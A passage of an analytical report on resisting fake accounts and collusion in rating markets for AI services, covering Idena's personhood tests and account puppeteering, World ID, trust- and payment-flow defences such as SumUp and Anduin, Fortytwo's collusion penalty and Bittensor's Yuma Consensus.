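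Some networks avoid both issuers and vouching by holding gatherings in many places at the same time, so that nobody can attend two, and giving everyone present one token. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, calls these gatherings pseudonym parties and prefers them to identity checks, which he regards as prone to exclusion, theft and coercion.

### Idena's simultaneous tests

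Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019, used online gatherings to check that each account belonged to a different person. Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at the same minute and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed four pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story. In an example from *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025), someone mixes flour with other ingredients, fries the dough and ends up with pancakes. Participants made the puzzles, and the answer that most of them chose counted as correct. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotes, that a very quick person could pass with two accounts at once, or in rare cases three.

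Every Idena account that passed the test could earn rewards and, after two tests, vote on changes to the network. Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up a fifth of everything an account earned, and anyone with the account's private key could withdraw that money, which closed the account. A buyer therefore had to trust the seller not to keep a copy of the key and empty the account. The buyer also had to pass the test every few weeks.

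An account typically earned between $2 and $14 per test, for at most half an hour's work. That is a good wage in much of the world, and some people began hiring others to earn it for them. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. Operators gave recruits a modified version of Idena's software that hid the private key. The recruits logged in at the appointed time and solved the puzzles. The operators paid them in local currency, kept the keys and collected the rewards. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team that he had more than 500 people working this way.

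Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where they confirmed the practice. Nobody knows what the operators actually paid, but at those wages half an hour would cost $0.36 in Indonesia and $1.09 in Russia. Even if an account earned only $2, the operator would keep $1.64 or $0.91 before running costs. The cost per account, c, in the formula for when an attack is profitable is then negative, because the network's rewards exceed what the operator pays to control the account. Operators could profit in the same way from a rating market that pays every verified person.

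### 23 operators

*Compressed to 0* is a rare inside audit of a personhood network. Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both hold its tokens, but Ohlhaver holds none. The three combined blockchain records with public discussions and private messages from operators. For the period before March 2021, they had only anecdotes and some suspicious transfers, because each account in a group looked like an individual running a separate computer.

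In that month Idena introduced delegation, which let accounts join an openly declared pool and share its computer. The designers had given up on banning groups and hoped to make them visible. Delegation also saved operators money, because a pool needed one computer instead of one per account. If an operator has *a* accounts, earns a reward *R* and pays a wage *w* for each, and pays *k* to run a computer, delegation raises the operator's profit from *a*(*R* − *w* − *k*) to *a*(*R* − *w*) − *k*. If a computer cost $1 per round, an operator with 500 accounts saved $499 per round.

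The researchers examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. They looked for signs that one person held the keys, such as many accounts joining or closing one after another, and members' earlier savings flowing to the operator before he had done anything for them. Every pool showed such signs, with minor exceptions. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same owner, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 operators. In May 2022 these operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

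There is strong evidence that operators held the keys, but it is less certain that the people behind the accounts were puppets, since some may have understood the arrangement and preferred to let someone else handle the technical work. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer puppeteering partly because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from cheated customers. Operators with about 14% of all accounts admitted paying people to take the tests. An Egyptian operator's video showed children taking part, though it is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game. An operator who holds 500 keys can submit 500 ratings with or without the owners' consent, so the distinction hardly matters for a rating market.

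The share may well be higher than 40%. The study left out 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts, which held another 21.5% of the network and, like the confirmed cases, kept little money in their wallets.

Harder puzzles would not have helped, because they only keep out programs and every one of these accounts had a human to solve them. In December 2020 Idena began putting watermarks on the tests to tell people what they were taking part in, but the pools kept growing. Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest that some participants couldn't read the warnings or had no reason to care, and that operators could easily replace anyone who objected.

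One measure that worked was Idena's rule giving each pool a single vote, however many accounts it had. In May 2022 pools with more than 15 accounts had 61% of the accounts but 2.4% of the votes. People on their own had 27% of the accounts and 89% of the votes, and they were able to pass a change in the rules. But the operators had declared their pools voluntarily, because they wanted the rewards and cared little about the votes. An attacker in a rating market wants the votes, so he would have a strong reason not to declare his accounts as a pool.

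### Idena since 2022

The new rules tied rewards to locked tokens, and each additional token earned less than the last. An operator could no longer profit from people without also locking tokens, and all three of the largest networks later collapsed. But Idena also gave up its aim of paying every person the same. It had split its blockchain into four parts in 2021 to handle a growing number of users, but by November 2022 it was running as a single chain again.

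Plesner and colleagues tested AI models from 2024 on Idena's puzzles from about 30 early rounds. The best single model solved 77.9% and a combination of fifteen solved 85.2%, compared with 95.3% for humans. Idena requires 75% for its "verified" status and 92% for "human", so these models could already average above the lower threshold. There is little reason to expect the higher threshold to keep out the models of late 2026.

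Idena was still running in spring 2025, when it applied for support from the funding platform Gitcoin (Gitcoin, *IDENA*, 2025). In January 2026 Human Passport, which combines several kinds of evidence to score how likely an account is to be a unique human, stopped accepting Idena accounts. Its notice, *Idena Stamp (Retired)*, gives no reason. Idena's website still promises an identity that "can not be bought and sold", which may be true but doesn't rule out renting one.

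### The price of a World ID

World is more than a thousand times larger than Idena ever was. By March 2026 it reported nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. A month later it announced integrations with Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign. However, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) noted that World had struggled to win over ordinary internet users.

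World has no published audit comparable to Idena's, and the evidence of trade in its accounts is patchy. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* described reports, from before World's token launched in 2023, that fraudsters were buying iris scans to register. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 news reports about sellers on Chinese websites offering credentials from Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that a World ID once cost $30. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* describes a more recent screenshot, published by the crypto investigator ZachXBT, of verified accounts on sale from $0.50. The screenshot doesn't prove that the accounts work or that the seller has many of them.

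If that price is accurate, twenty accounts would cost $10, while twenty fake reviews on an ERC-8004 registry cost about five cents, so the check makes a single attack much more expensive. But each account gets a new code for every agent it reviews, so the buyer can use the same twenty accounts against a thousand agents, which reduces the cost of the accounts to one cent per agent.

World has added features that make bought accounts less reliable. Version 4.0 lets a person recover her World ID and replace its keys. If a seller can do this after the sale, the buyer may lose the account at any time. World has also designed face checks on the phone, which would require the seller to be present whenever the buyer uses the account. But a buyer who cannot keep an account without its owner has to keep paying the owner. On Idena, similar obstacles to selling accounts came before puppeteering, and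 Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that the obstacles encouraged it.

Regulators have mostly been concerned with how World handles biometric data. Biometric Update reported that in October 2025 Colombia's competition authority ordered World to shut down there for breaking the rules on such data, and Thai authorities made an arrest in a raid on a service that exchanged World's tokens.

### Agents that act for a verified person

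In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their World IDs to AI agents. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, wrote that a company founded to protect people from bots was now "helping bots borrow a person's humanity." A World Foundation engineer told DL News that the purpose was fairness, because agents that can pay for things by themselves can buy up every concert ticket, and a limit per person prevents that however many agents each person has. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World extended agent verification to banks in October.

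A limit per person makes sense for tickets, where it doesn't matter who clicks the button, but it isn't enough for a rating market that wants human opinions. AgentKit can link an agent's rating to one person, but it can't show that the person read the answers. Delegation could also make renting out an identity easier, since an owner could authorise an agent that takes its instructions from somebody else.

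### If the check were perfect

Even if every account belonged to exactly one living person, that person could still rent it out or accept a bribe for a particular rating. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that systems like World ID control who gets in, and that their guarantees hold only while nobody can resell, share or automate the credential.

A rater could also ask a chatbot which answer is better and submit its verdict. Raters who earn a few dollars an hour have good reason to do so, and a click on one of two answers doesn't show whether a person or a chatbot chose it. If 30% of raters submit the same model's verdicts, they move the result as much as one party with 30% of the votes would, even if none of them conspired. More frequent identity checks would not solve the problem, because a rater could pass a face check a second before submitting the chatbot's verdict.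 The market would have to examine the ratings, for example by including some questions where the better answer is already known.

The checks also burden honest people. Iris patterns can't be changed if they leak, and the enrolment device has to capture them unencrypted. People can avoid the scan by using an official document, but Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* reports World's claim that over half the world's population lacks one that a computer can verify. World has an interest in that claim, since it sells the alternative. Picture puzzles exclude blind people, and a test at a fixed time favours some time zones. Idena's test is currently at 15:00 UTC, which is midnight in Tokyo.

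Whether to require proof that each rater is a different person depends on what the ratings are for. On a site that pays small sums for casual opinions, even a credential that costs 50 cents on the black market would make it unprofitable to open accounts for joining bonuses of a few cents. The same credential would do little to stop a company for which a place on a leaderboard is worth thousands of dollars. It also wouldn't show which raters are physicians, because a credential designed to hide a person's identity hides their qualifications too, unless the issuer adds them.

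A strict requirement also changes whose opinions the market collects. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reported that World's app was available in more than 150 countries by October 2026, but users still had to visit an Orb to prove they were human. By March, 18 million people had done so, about 0.2% of the world's population, and many of them came for free tokens. A market open only to them would have fewer fake raters, but its scores would reflect the preferences of people who lived near an Orb.

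## Limiting fake accounts by tracing payments, trust and votes

Some defences let anyone join, including fake accounts, but limit what a group of accounts can achieve. They usually count a vote only if a chain of trust or past payments connects the voter to somebody already trusted.

Suppose the founder of a website collects votes on a chatbot. She trusts Ann and Ben, and Ann trusts Carl and Dora. Ben has carelessly trusted Mallory, who owns 1,000 fake accounts. Each link has a capacity, the number of votes that can pass along it:

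```
Founder --3-- Ann --1-- Carl
   |           |
   |           +----1-- Dora
   |
   +------2-- Ben --1-- Mallory --1000-- 1,000 fake accounts
```

Everyone has one vote, which must travel along the links to the founder. The votes of Ann, Carl and Dora fill the link with a capacity of 3. Ben's vote takes one of the two places on the other link, leaving one for Mallory's side. The founder therefore counts four honest votes and one false one. Mallory can open a million more accounts and connect them however he likes, but all their votes must pass through his link with Ben.

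The largest number of votes that can reach the founder at once is called the maximum flow. It cannot exceed the total capacity of any cut, a set of links whose removal would separate the voters from the founder. For Mallory's accounts, the single link with Ben is a cut with a capacity of 1, so at most one of their votes can reach the founder. To get more false votes to the founder, he has to persuade more honest people to trust him, which is much harder than opening accounts.

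### SumUp

Tran, Min and colleagues applied this idea to votes in SumUp, a system described in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Rating*. The capacities are hard to choose. If every link carried one vote, the founder in the example could collect only two votes. Raising every capacity lets in more honest votes, but also more false ones.

SumUp lets links near the collector carry more votes than links further out. The collector decides how many votes she wants and sends out that many tickets. Each person who receives tickets keeps one and passes on the rest in equal shares. A link's capacity is one more than the number of tickets sent along it, except on the collector's own links, where the two numbers are equal. After a few steps the tickets run out, and every link beyond that point can carry only one vote.

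Tran and colleagues set the number of tickets in SumUp at about the square root of the number of users, or 1,000 for a site with a million users. They prove that an attacker at a random position in a well-connected network then gets about one false vote for each link to an honest user. In simulations on the social networks of YouTube, Flickr and LiveJournal, SumUp counted more than 80% of the honest votes.

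An attacker close to the vote collector gets more false votes counted. In one simulation where the collector had a direct link to an attacker, SumUp counted 350 false votes and only 45% of the honest ones. The collector can respond by marking votes as false, which reduces the capacity of the links that carried them. One round of marking cut the false votes to roughly one per attacking link.

Tran and colleagues also looked for real attacks on Digg, a site where users voted news articles onto the front page. They used SumUp to recount the votes on 137,480 successful articles, with Digg's founder as the collector. SumUp accepted less than half of the votes for 800 of them. The researchers inspected 30 of these and found no obvious sign of an attack in 15. Among articles with less than a fifth of their votes accepted, 10 of 30 showed no obvious sign of an attack. Most of the suspicious articles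 had unusually many votes from accounts outside the main network, and most of those accounts had no followers. New users have no followers either, so SumUp would often ignore their votes.

### The need for a trusted starting point

SumUp works only if the collector is trustworthy, because an attacker could copy the whole honest network and nobody could tell from the links alone which network was real.

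Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that no reputation system can be general, trustless and Sybil-resistant at once. A general system can assess any kind of contribution, and a trustless one doesn't depend on any particular trusted party. If an organisation checks identities and keeps the scores, the system can cover any work and resist fake accounts, but everyone has to trust the organisation. Cryptographic proofs remove that need but suit only work that a computer can verify, such as file storage. Feedback between participants can cover any work without a trusted party, but fake accounts can manipulate it.

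The paper supports the conjecture with these examples but does not prove it. SumUp fits the pattern because it can rate anything and limits fake accounts but needs a trusted collector. Each user can act as their own collector, but then everyone gets different scores, and a network that pays providers by score would have to decide whose scores to use.

Nasrulin and colleagues also identify a problem with using maximum flow. If a network computes a separate flow to each account and uses it as that account's reputation, all 1,000 of Mallory's accounts get a score of 1, because each calculation can use the full capacity of the link with Ben. If rewards depend on reputation, Mallory's income grows with the number of accounts. SumUp avoids this by computing a single flow for all the votes on an item, so that the votes share the capacity of the links.

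MeritRank limits fake accounts by reducing the reputation of accounts that are many steps away or reachable only through one intermediary. In simulated attacks on a network of 2,057 users of the MakerDAO forum, with up to 50 fake accounts, both reductions limited the attacker's gain. But they also hurt a genuine newcomer who knows only one member. A third measure, giving old feedback less weight, made attacks more profitable because the attacker could keep adding new accounts.

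### Anduin: payments as evidence of trust

AI agents rarely declare whom they trust, but their payments are on public record. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses these payments to rate providers. Its dataset contains 66 million payments made through x402, a pay-per-request protocol, on 16 blockchains over 157 days. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Suppose a buyer has often paid a translation service and now needs a search service. Anduin finds other customers of the translation service and checks which search services they have paid. The amounts paid set the capacity of each step from the buyer to the translation service, on to its other customers, and from them to the search services. An attacker can pay his own fake search service from any number of customer accounts, but to connect those accounts to the buyer, he must also spend money at the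 translation service, and he doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the fake service's score cannot exceed what the attacker spends at services the buyer already uses, however many accounts he has.

The paper proposes three algorithms. Suppose the buyer has paid the translation service $4. A second customer has paid $8 to the translation service and $8 to a search service, and a third has paid $1 to each.

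- Plain maximum flow gives the search service a score of 4, because only the buyer's own $4 can flow out of her account.
- The summation method compares the buyer with each customer separately. It counts $4 for the larger customer and $1 for the smaller one, a total of 5.
- The amplified method multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers who connect the two services. The two customers share a capacity of 8, and the score is 8.

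To test the algorithms, Ramji and colleagues took the payments from the 90 days before June 21, 2026, and selected 813 buyers who paid an established provider for the first time in the following month. They checked how often each method ranked that provider first, out of 381 candidates on average. Then they simulated an attacker and calculated the least the attacker would have to spend to get a fake provider ranked first, or in the top five, for all 813 buyers.

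| Method | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Count shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Anduin, plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 |
| Anduin, summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

Counting shared customers is a simple form of collaborative filtering, the method behind many shopping recommendations. The amplified method is about as accurate as counting shared customers and much harder to manipulate. Plain flow predicts poorly because it often gives several providers the same score.

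Ramji and colleagues mainly claim that manipulation costs 20% of the buyers' spending and is 23 times harder than under collaborative filtering. Both figures are based on the $8,259 in the table, or about $10 per buyer. That is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days, and 23 times the $358 needed under collaborative filtering. Reaching only the top five costs an attacker 4% of the buyers' spending, 12 times the cost under collaborative filtering. Coming first for the single largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. Whether the attack would be profitable depends on how much the buyers would then spend with the fake provider, which these figures don't measure.

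The real costs may also be lower than Anduin's estimates, which add an assumed fee of 1.7 cents to the weight of every payment. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company relaying an x402 payment covers the fee. An attacker who makes one-cent purchases would therefore get 2.7 cents of weight for each cent he spends, and might need little more than a third of the published amounts. Counting only the money paid would fix this, and the amplified method's accuracy would fall only from 22.8% to 22.5%.

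Ling and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the payments reflect real customers' choices. They studied 137 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain up to June 2026 and classified 21% as fictitious, because the payer and recipient were the same wallet or the money only circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets, some of which may belong to legitimate platforms that manage customers' wallets. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from an account to itself and ignored providers with only one buyer, but these filters would not exclude an operator with several wallets. Their accuracy figures may therefore partly measure how well Anduin predicts scripts that pay their own operators.

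The proof also has limits, because it assumes that the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already uses and that no honest customer has ever paid the fake provider. An attacker could violate both assumptions by first selling something cheap and useful.

Newcomers are at a disadvantage under Anduin as well. A buyer with no payment history gets no ratings, and a new provider has no rating until a customer of some familiar service tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of vetted providers, which brings back a trusted party.

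### AgentValve: a cap on losses

*AgentValve*, published in October 2026, limits payments instead of ratings. A buyer can pay a provider $5 only if she finds routes to the provider that have at least $5 of unused trust. A smart contract reserves that trust until she reports on the job. If she is satisfied, the contract releases the trust and adds a direct link worth $5 from her to the provider. If she complains, the reserved trust disappears along the full length of those routes.

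If honest agents have extended two links of $10 each to a group of fake providers, the group can put at most $20 of honest buyers' money at risk in total at any moment, however many accounts it has. But losses can add up over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the contract releases the trust and the provider can cheat again. A provider can also do small jobs honestly to earn more trust before cheating on a large one.

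The developers tested a prototype on a local Ethereum test chain, using a 1,055-agent network derived from real transactions, as well as larger artificial networks. When they added up to 10,000 fake accounts, the amount at risk stayed the same. Under a rule that added up positive reviews, the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold. The test shows that the software enforces the limit, but the developers kept the links from honest agents to attackers fixed, so they did not test how easily an attacker could gain more of them.

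A new provider has to buy its initial trust, paying a non-refundable fee of $10 for $10 of trust. A new buyer can make her first payment without any trust, but only to a provider that one of the system's designated trusted accounts already backs. Established agents may also find that some payments fail. In the network derived from Ethereum, 44% of sampled payments were larger than the available trust could support by any route. In the largest artificial network, where every agent had six outgoing links, nearly all payments went through if the rules allowed long enough routes. Even the simplest payment costs 4 to 21 cents to process on Ethereum, many times the one-cent median in Ramji and colleagues' data.

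The tests of MeritRank, Anduin and AgentValve all used simulated attackers, even where the underlying records were real. The Digg study probably caught some real attackers, but it applied SumUp to old votes, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

### Fortytwo: models that favour each other

A network can also look for collusion in the ratings, without any record of trust or payments. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which each computer, or node, uses a language model to answer the user's question and then compares random pairs of the other nodes' answers. The network combines these comparisons into a ranking, giving more weight to nodes with a good record, and returns the top-ranked answer. New nodes must first pass a series of test questions, so each fake account takes computing time to set up.

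To catch colluders, the network tracks how often each node ranks each other node in the top half. If node i does this for node j in a share c of their rounds together, j's weight with i becomes

w × exp(−λ × max(0, c − τ))

where w is j's normal weight, λ the penalty factor, typically 10 to 20, and τ a threshold. Larin and colleagues typically set the threshold at 1.2 times the share expected if nodes ranked each other at random. In a large network that share is about 0.5, so the threshold is 0.6.

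With a penalty factor of 10, if a peer ranks a node in the top half 70% of the time, the node keeps 37% of its weight with that peer. At 80%, it keeps 14%. If the peer always ranks it in the top half, the exponent is −10 × 0.4 = −4, and the node keeps about 2%. Raising the factor to 20 reduces that to 0.03%.

The formula gives the same result whether the two nodes are colluding or one of them is good. Honest peers should rank a strong model among weaker ones in the top half nearly every time, so random ranking is the wrong baseline for a network meant to find the best answers. Larin and colleagues do not address this problem, and their limitations section discusses only delays and the difficulty of interpreting results.

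The damage to the answers may be small. When Larin and colleagues removed the weighting by track record, accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 84.9% to 83.2%. But nodes with better reputations also earn more, so the penalty could cost the best nodes much of their income. Colluders can rank each other in the top half 60% of the time without penalty.

Comparing a peer's opinion of a node with everyone else's would work better. A peer that ranks a node in the top half 95% of the time would look suspicious if the others did so only 40% of the time, but not if they did so 93% of the time. This comparison would fail if most of the nodes were colluding.

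Larin and colleagues report that running several identities was never profitable in their simulations when the penalty factor was above 10 and joining cost much more than operating. But the revenue formula in their economic analysis leaves out the threshold. Under that formula, two fake accounts that rank each other in the top half 50% of the time, as expected by chance, each keep 0.7% of their revenue. If the simulations used this formula, they provide little evidence about the rule with the threshold.

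### Trained classifiers

Another approach is to train a classifier on accounts already labelled as fake or genuine. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with data from a token giveaway by Binance, the crypto exchange where several of the researchers work. The classifier uses 75 features of an account's transactions, such as how soon the account joined the giveaway after receiving its first funds. The researchers removed exchange wallets from the data, which avoids one source of error in grouping wallets by their first funder.

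The data covered 193,701 accounts, of which Binance had labelled 23,240 as Sybils. The giveaway involved a token meant for customers who had passed Binance's identity check, so the check had apparently not kept Sybils out. Binance identified suspects through manual analysis and clustering, and took back their rewards. It then labelled as Sybils those who did not appeal or whose appeal failed. The label could therefore include honest users who didn't notice the decision or didn't think the reward was worth an appeal.

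Liu and colleagues report precision and recall above 0.9. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that carry the Sybil label, and recall is the share of labelled Sybils that the classifier flags. If both were exactly 0.9, the classifier would flag about 2,300 of the 170,000 accounts without the label, or 1.4%.

The same classifier would do worse where fake accounts are rarer. In a market with 100,000 raters, of whom 1% are fake, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 fakes but also flag about 1,350 honest raters, so six in ten flagged raters would be honest. Newcomers would probably be most at risk of being wrongly flagged, since someone who opens a wallet to join a paid rating scheme has a short history and starts rating soon after the first deposit, much like a fake account. A market that withheld pay from flagged raters would need an appeals process like Binance's, and reviewing each appeal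 by hand could easily cost more than the few dollars in dispute.

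## Stake-weighted scoring and colluding validators

Bittensor weights each validator's scores by stake, so someone with 100 tokens has the same influence whether they keep them in one account or divide them among a hundred. This lets the network admit anyone without scanning irises or tracing payments to find out which accounts have the same owner.

Blockchains use stake in the same way to agree on transactions. *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025) explains that older systems counted validators on a known list equally, whereas a proof-of-stake blockchain needs the agreement of validators holding two thirds of the stake. Tokens, unlike accounts, are limited in number. Their owners also have a reason to protect the system, because a successful attack would probably lower the tokens' price.

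The drawback of stake weighting is that influence depends on wealth. A speculator with 1,000 tokens has a hundred times the influence of a physician with ten, even on medical answers. The physician can ask other holders to delegate their tokens to her, but delegation weakens the argument that attackers would hurt themselves by lowering the value of their own tokens. A validator that owns one token and votes with 99 delegated by others bears only 1% of the loss if the price collapses.

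Stake weighting doesn't stop providers from using several accounts either. Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI task. A provider's income depends on its scores, not its own stake, so an owner who runs the same model under ten accounts may collect ten rewards if the validators don't notice. Registration costs money, and a subnet has room for only 256 participants, but neither rules this out.

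### Yuma Consensus

According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), 41% of each subnet's newly created tokens go to providers, 41% to validators and their delegators, and 18% to the subnet's owner. A procedure called Yuma Consensus divides the first two shares, using formulas set out in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*.

Suppose a subnet has two providers, A and B. Honest validators with 60% of the stake score A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. The validators with the other 40% secretly own B and reverse the scores. In the formulas below, Wᵢⱼ is the score that validator i gives provider j, and Sᵢ is validator i's share of the stake. Each validator's scores add up to 1.

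If the network simply averaged the scores by stake, B would get 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, or 42% of the providers' reward. To prevent this, Yuma Consensus first calculates a ceiling Mⱼ for each provider, the stake-weighted median:

Mⱼ = the highest score w such that validators with Wᵢⱼ ≥ w hold at least a share κ of the stake

The usual value of κ is 0.5. Validators with 60% of the stake gave A at least 0.9, so A's ceiling is 0.9. Only 40% support a score of 0.9 for B, so B's ceiling drops to 0.1, which everyone supports. The network then cuts every score above the ceiling down to it:

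Vᵢⱼ = min(Wᵢⱼ, Mⱼ)

The colluders' 0.9 for B becomes 0.1, and the other three scores stay as they were. The clipped scores, weighted by stake, give each provider a total Rⱼ and a share Iⱼ of the reward:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ × Vᵢⱼ

Iⱼ = Rⱼ / Σₖ Rₖ

A's total is 0.58 and B's is 0.1, so B gets 0.1/0.68, or about 15%. This is still more than the 10% that the honest validators think it deserves. Clipping only lowers scores that are too high, so the colluders' score of 0.1 for A still reduces A's total.

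Validators earn dividends through bonds, which are shares in the providers they have rated highly. The network calculates them from a mixture of the original and the clipped scores:

Uᵢⱼ = (1 − β) × Wᵢⱼ + β × Vᵢⱼ

Bᵢⱼ = Sᵢ × Uᵢⱼ / Σₖ (Sₖ × Uₖⱼ)

The penalty β is 1 by default, so only clipped scores count, but a subnet can lower it. The colluders hold 0.04/0.58, or 7%, of the bonds in A and 40% of the bonds in B. A validator's share of the dividends is the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by the provider's reward:

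Dᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ × Iⱼ

For the colluders, this is 7% of A's 85% plus 40% of B's 15%, or about 12%. In practice bonds change slowly, because the network typically combines 10% of the newly calculated bond with 90% of the old one. A validator who recognises a good provider early therefore earns more from it for a while, and a sudden change in scores has little immediate effect. Some subnets now use a newer version of this step.

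The table compares the colluders' income, once bonds have settled, with what they would earn by scoring honestly. The last column leaves out the subnet owner's 18%.

| Colluders' stake and behaviour | B's share of provider reward | Colluders' share of dividends | Colluders' share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, honest scores | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 40%, reversed scores, no clipping | 42% | 40% | 41% |
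| 40%, reversed scores, clipping | 15% | 12% | 13% |
| 51%, honest scores | 10% | 51% | 31% |
| 51%, reversed scores, clipping | 84% | 84% | 84% |

If the colluders hold 40% of the stake, collusion is profitable without clipping but halves their income with it. In this example, honest scores would earn them at least as much as any others. But with 51%, the colluders set the median. The network then clips the honest validators' score for A from 0.9 to 0.1 and cuts their dividends for disagreeing with the majority.

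Bittensor describes the penalty as slashing, which on other blockchains usually means confiscating stake, but its formulas only reduce dividends. Failed colluders therefore keep all their tokens and can go back to honest scoring. Delegators might leave them in the meantime, since each token backing the 40% coalition earns less than a third of the average dividend. With 51%, however, each token backing the colluders earns 64% more than the average, which would attract delegators who look only at returns.

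### How disagreement helps colluders

Real honest validators rarely agree exactly, as those in the example do. They may measure quality in different ways, and they often test providers on different tasks, so an inflated score can pass for a sincere opinion or the result of an unusual sample of questions.

Disagreement among honest validators also makes the median easier to move. Suppose a provider is one of hundreds, and honest scores for it are normally distributed with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 4. If the colluders own the provider, they back any score, however high, with their 40% of the stake. They need another 10% to reach half, which comes from the most generous sixth of the honest validators, so the ceiling is about 13.9. The colluders give zero to an equally good provider that they don't own, so half of the stake has to come from the honest validators alone. Five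 sixths of them must support a score for it to count, and the ceiling falls to about 6.1.

After the scores are clipped and added up, the colluders' provider earns about 3.3 times as much as its equally good rival. If the honest validators had all given both providers 10 points, the ratio would have been 1.7.

Bittensor tested the procedure in simulations with 512 participants, 64 of them validators. The colluders formed a single group and could give themselves any score. Rewards were added to each side's stake, so the honest side's share of the stake would shrink if its providers did too little of the useful work, as judged by honest validators. Bittensor looked for the smallest share of that work that would prevent this. To preserve a 60% stake, the honest side's providers needed to do 60% of the work if honest validators agreed exactly. The requirement rose to 67% when scores had a standard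 deviation of 20% of their average, and to 73% when it was 40%. According to Bittensor, real deviations are typically between 20% and 40%.

The same simulations compared different settings, each with the largest spread of scores. Without the penalty on validators' bonds, the honest side needed 78% instead of 73%. If validators received none of the rewards, it needed 82%, because colluders then had no dividends to lose. Setting κ to 0.4 let smaller coalitions manipulate rewards, while a κ of 0.6 removed all protection when honest validators had less than 60% of the stake. Increasing the penalty also hurts honest validators who recognise a promising provider before others do, and it gives validators a reason to copy each other's scores.

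Bittensor describes the danger as a "40% stake + 30% utility attack". A coalition with 40% of the stake whose providers do 30% of the useful work can earn more than 40% of the rewards, add them to its stake, and eventually hold a majority of it. An earlier design, in *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring* by Luus, Steeves and colleagues, used a weighted average instead of a median and had a similar weakness at 40% of the stake and 25% of the work.

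These results apply to a closed system in which everyone keeps their rewards and nobody buys or sells tokens. Real colluders could buy the missing 10%. The simulated stakes were also fairly equal, with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, so almost no validator had more than twice the average. If a few validators hold most of the stake, the median can depend on the judgement of one or two of them, and a coalition needs fewer members.

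### Who held the stake before 2025

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured how concentrated the stake was, using 6,664,830 daily records from all 64 subnets then active. The records cover 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 12, 2025.

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Larger and older subnets tended to be less concentrated, but this was also true of some subnets with more than 10,000 wallets. Those wallet counts presumably include wallets that left during the two years, since a subnet has room for only 256 participants at a time.

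The percentages partly reflect how few participants are validators. Most are providers, who don't need a large stake, and 1% of 256 is only two or three wallets. Lui and Sun also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, which barely changes when many wallets hold almost nothing. Its median was 0.089, about what eleven equal holders would produce. A market with that index counts as unconcentrated under the US antitrust thresholds they cite, but a voting system would still be vulnerable to collusion, because six of the eleven holders would form a majority and could easily coordinate in private.

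One company may also own several wallets, in which case the stake is more concentrated than it looks. But one validator's wallet may hold tokens from thousands of delegators, who could withdraw them if they discovered collusion.

Lui and Sun then asked whether Bittensor rewards stake or performance. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95, as expected from a formula that multiplies scores by stake. Among providers it was 0.50 to 0.80, and Lui and Sun conclude that stake largely drives providers' rewards too. However, a provider's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for its reward. The correlation more likely arises because successful providers keep some of their earnings as stake.

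Lui and Sun measured providers' performance by what Bittensor calls trust, the share of a provider's stake-weighted score that remains after clipping. Trust shows how far validators agree about a provider, not how good they think it is. If every validator in the example were honest, A and B would both have perfect trust, although A's score would be nine times as high. The weak correlation between trust and reward, 0.10 to 0.30, therefore doesn't show that Bittensor underpays good providers. Lui and Sun's suggestion to base part of a provider's pay on trust would also benefit a provider that everyone agrees is mediocre.

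Both researchers work at FLock.io, a decentralised-AI company that may have an interest in finding fault with a larger competitor. Their data come from public records, so others can check the concentration figures.

### Stake caps

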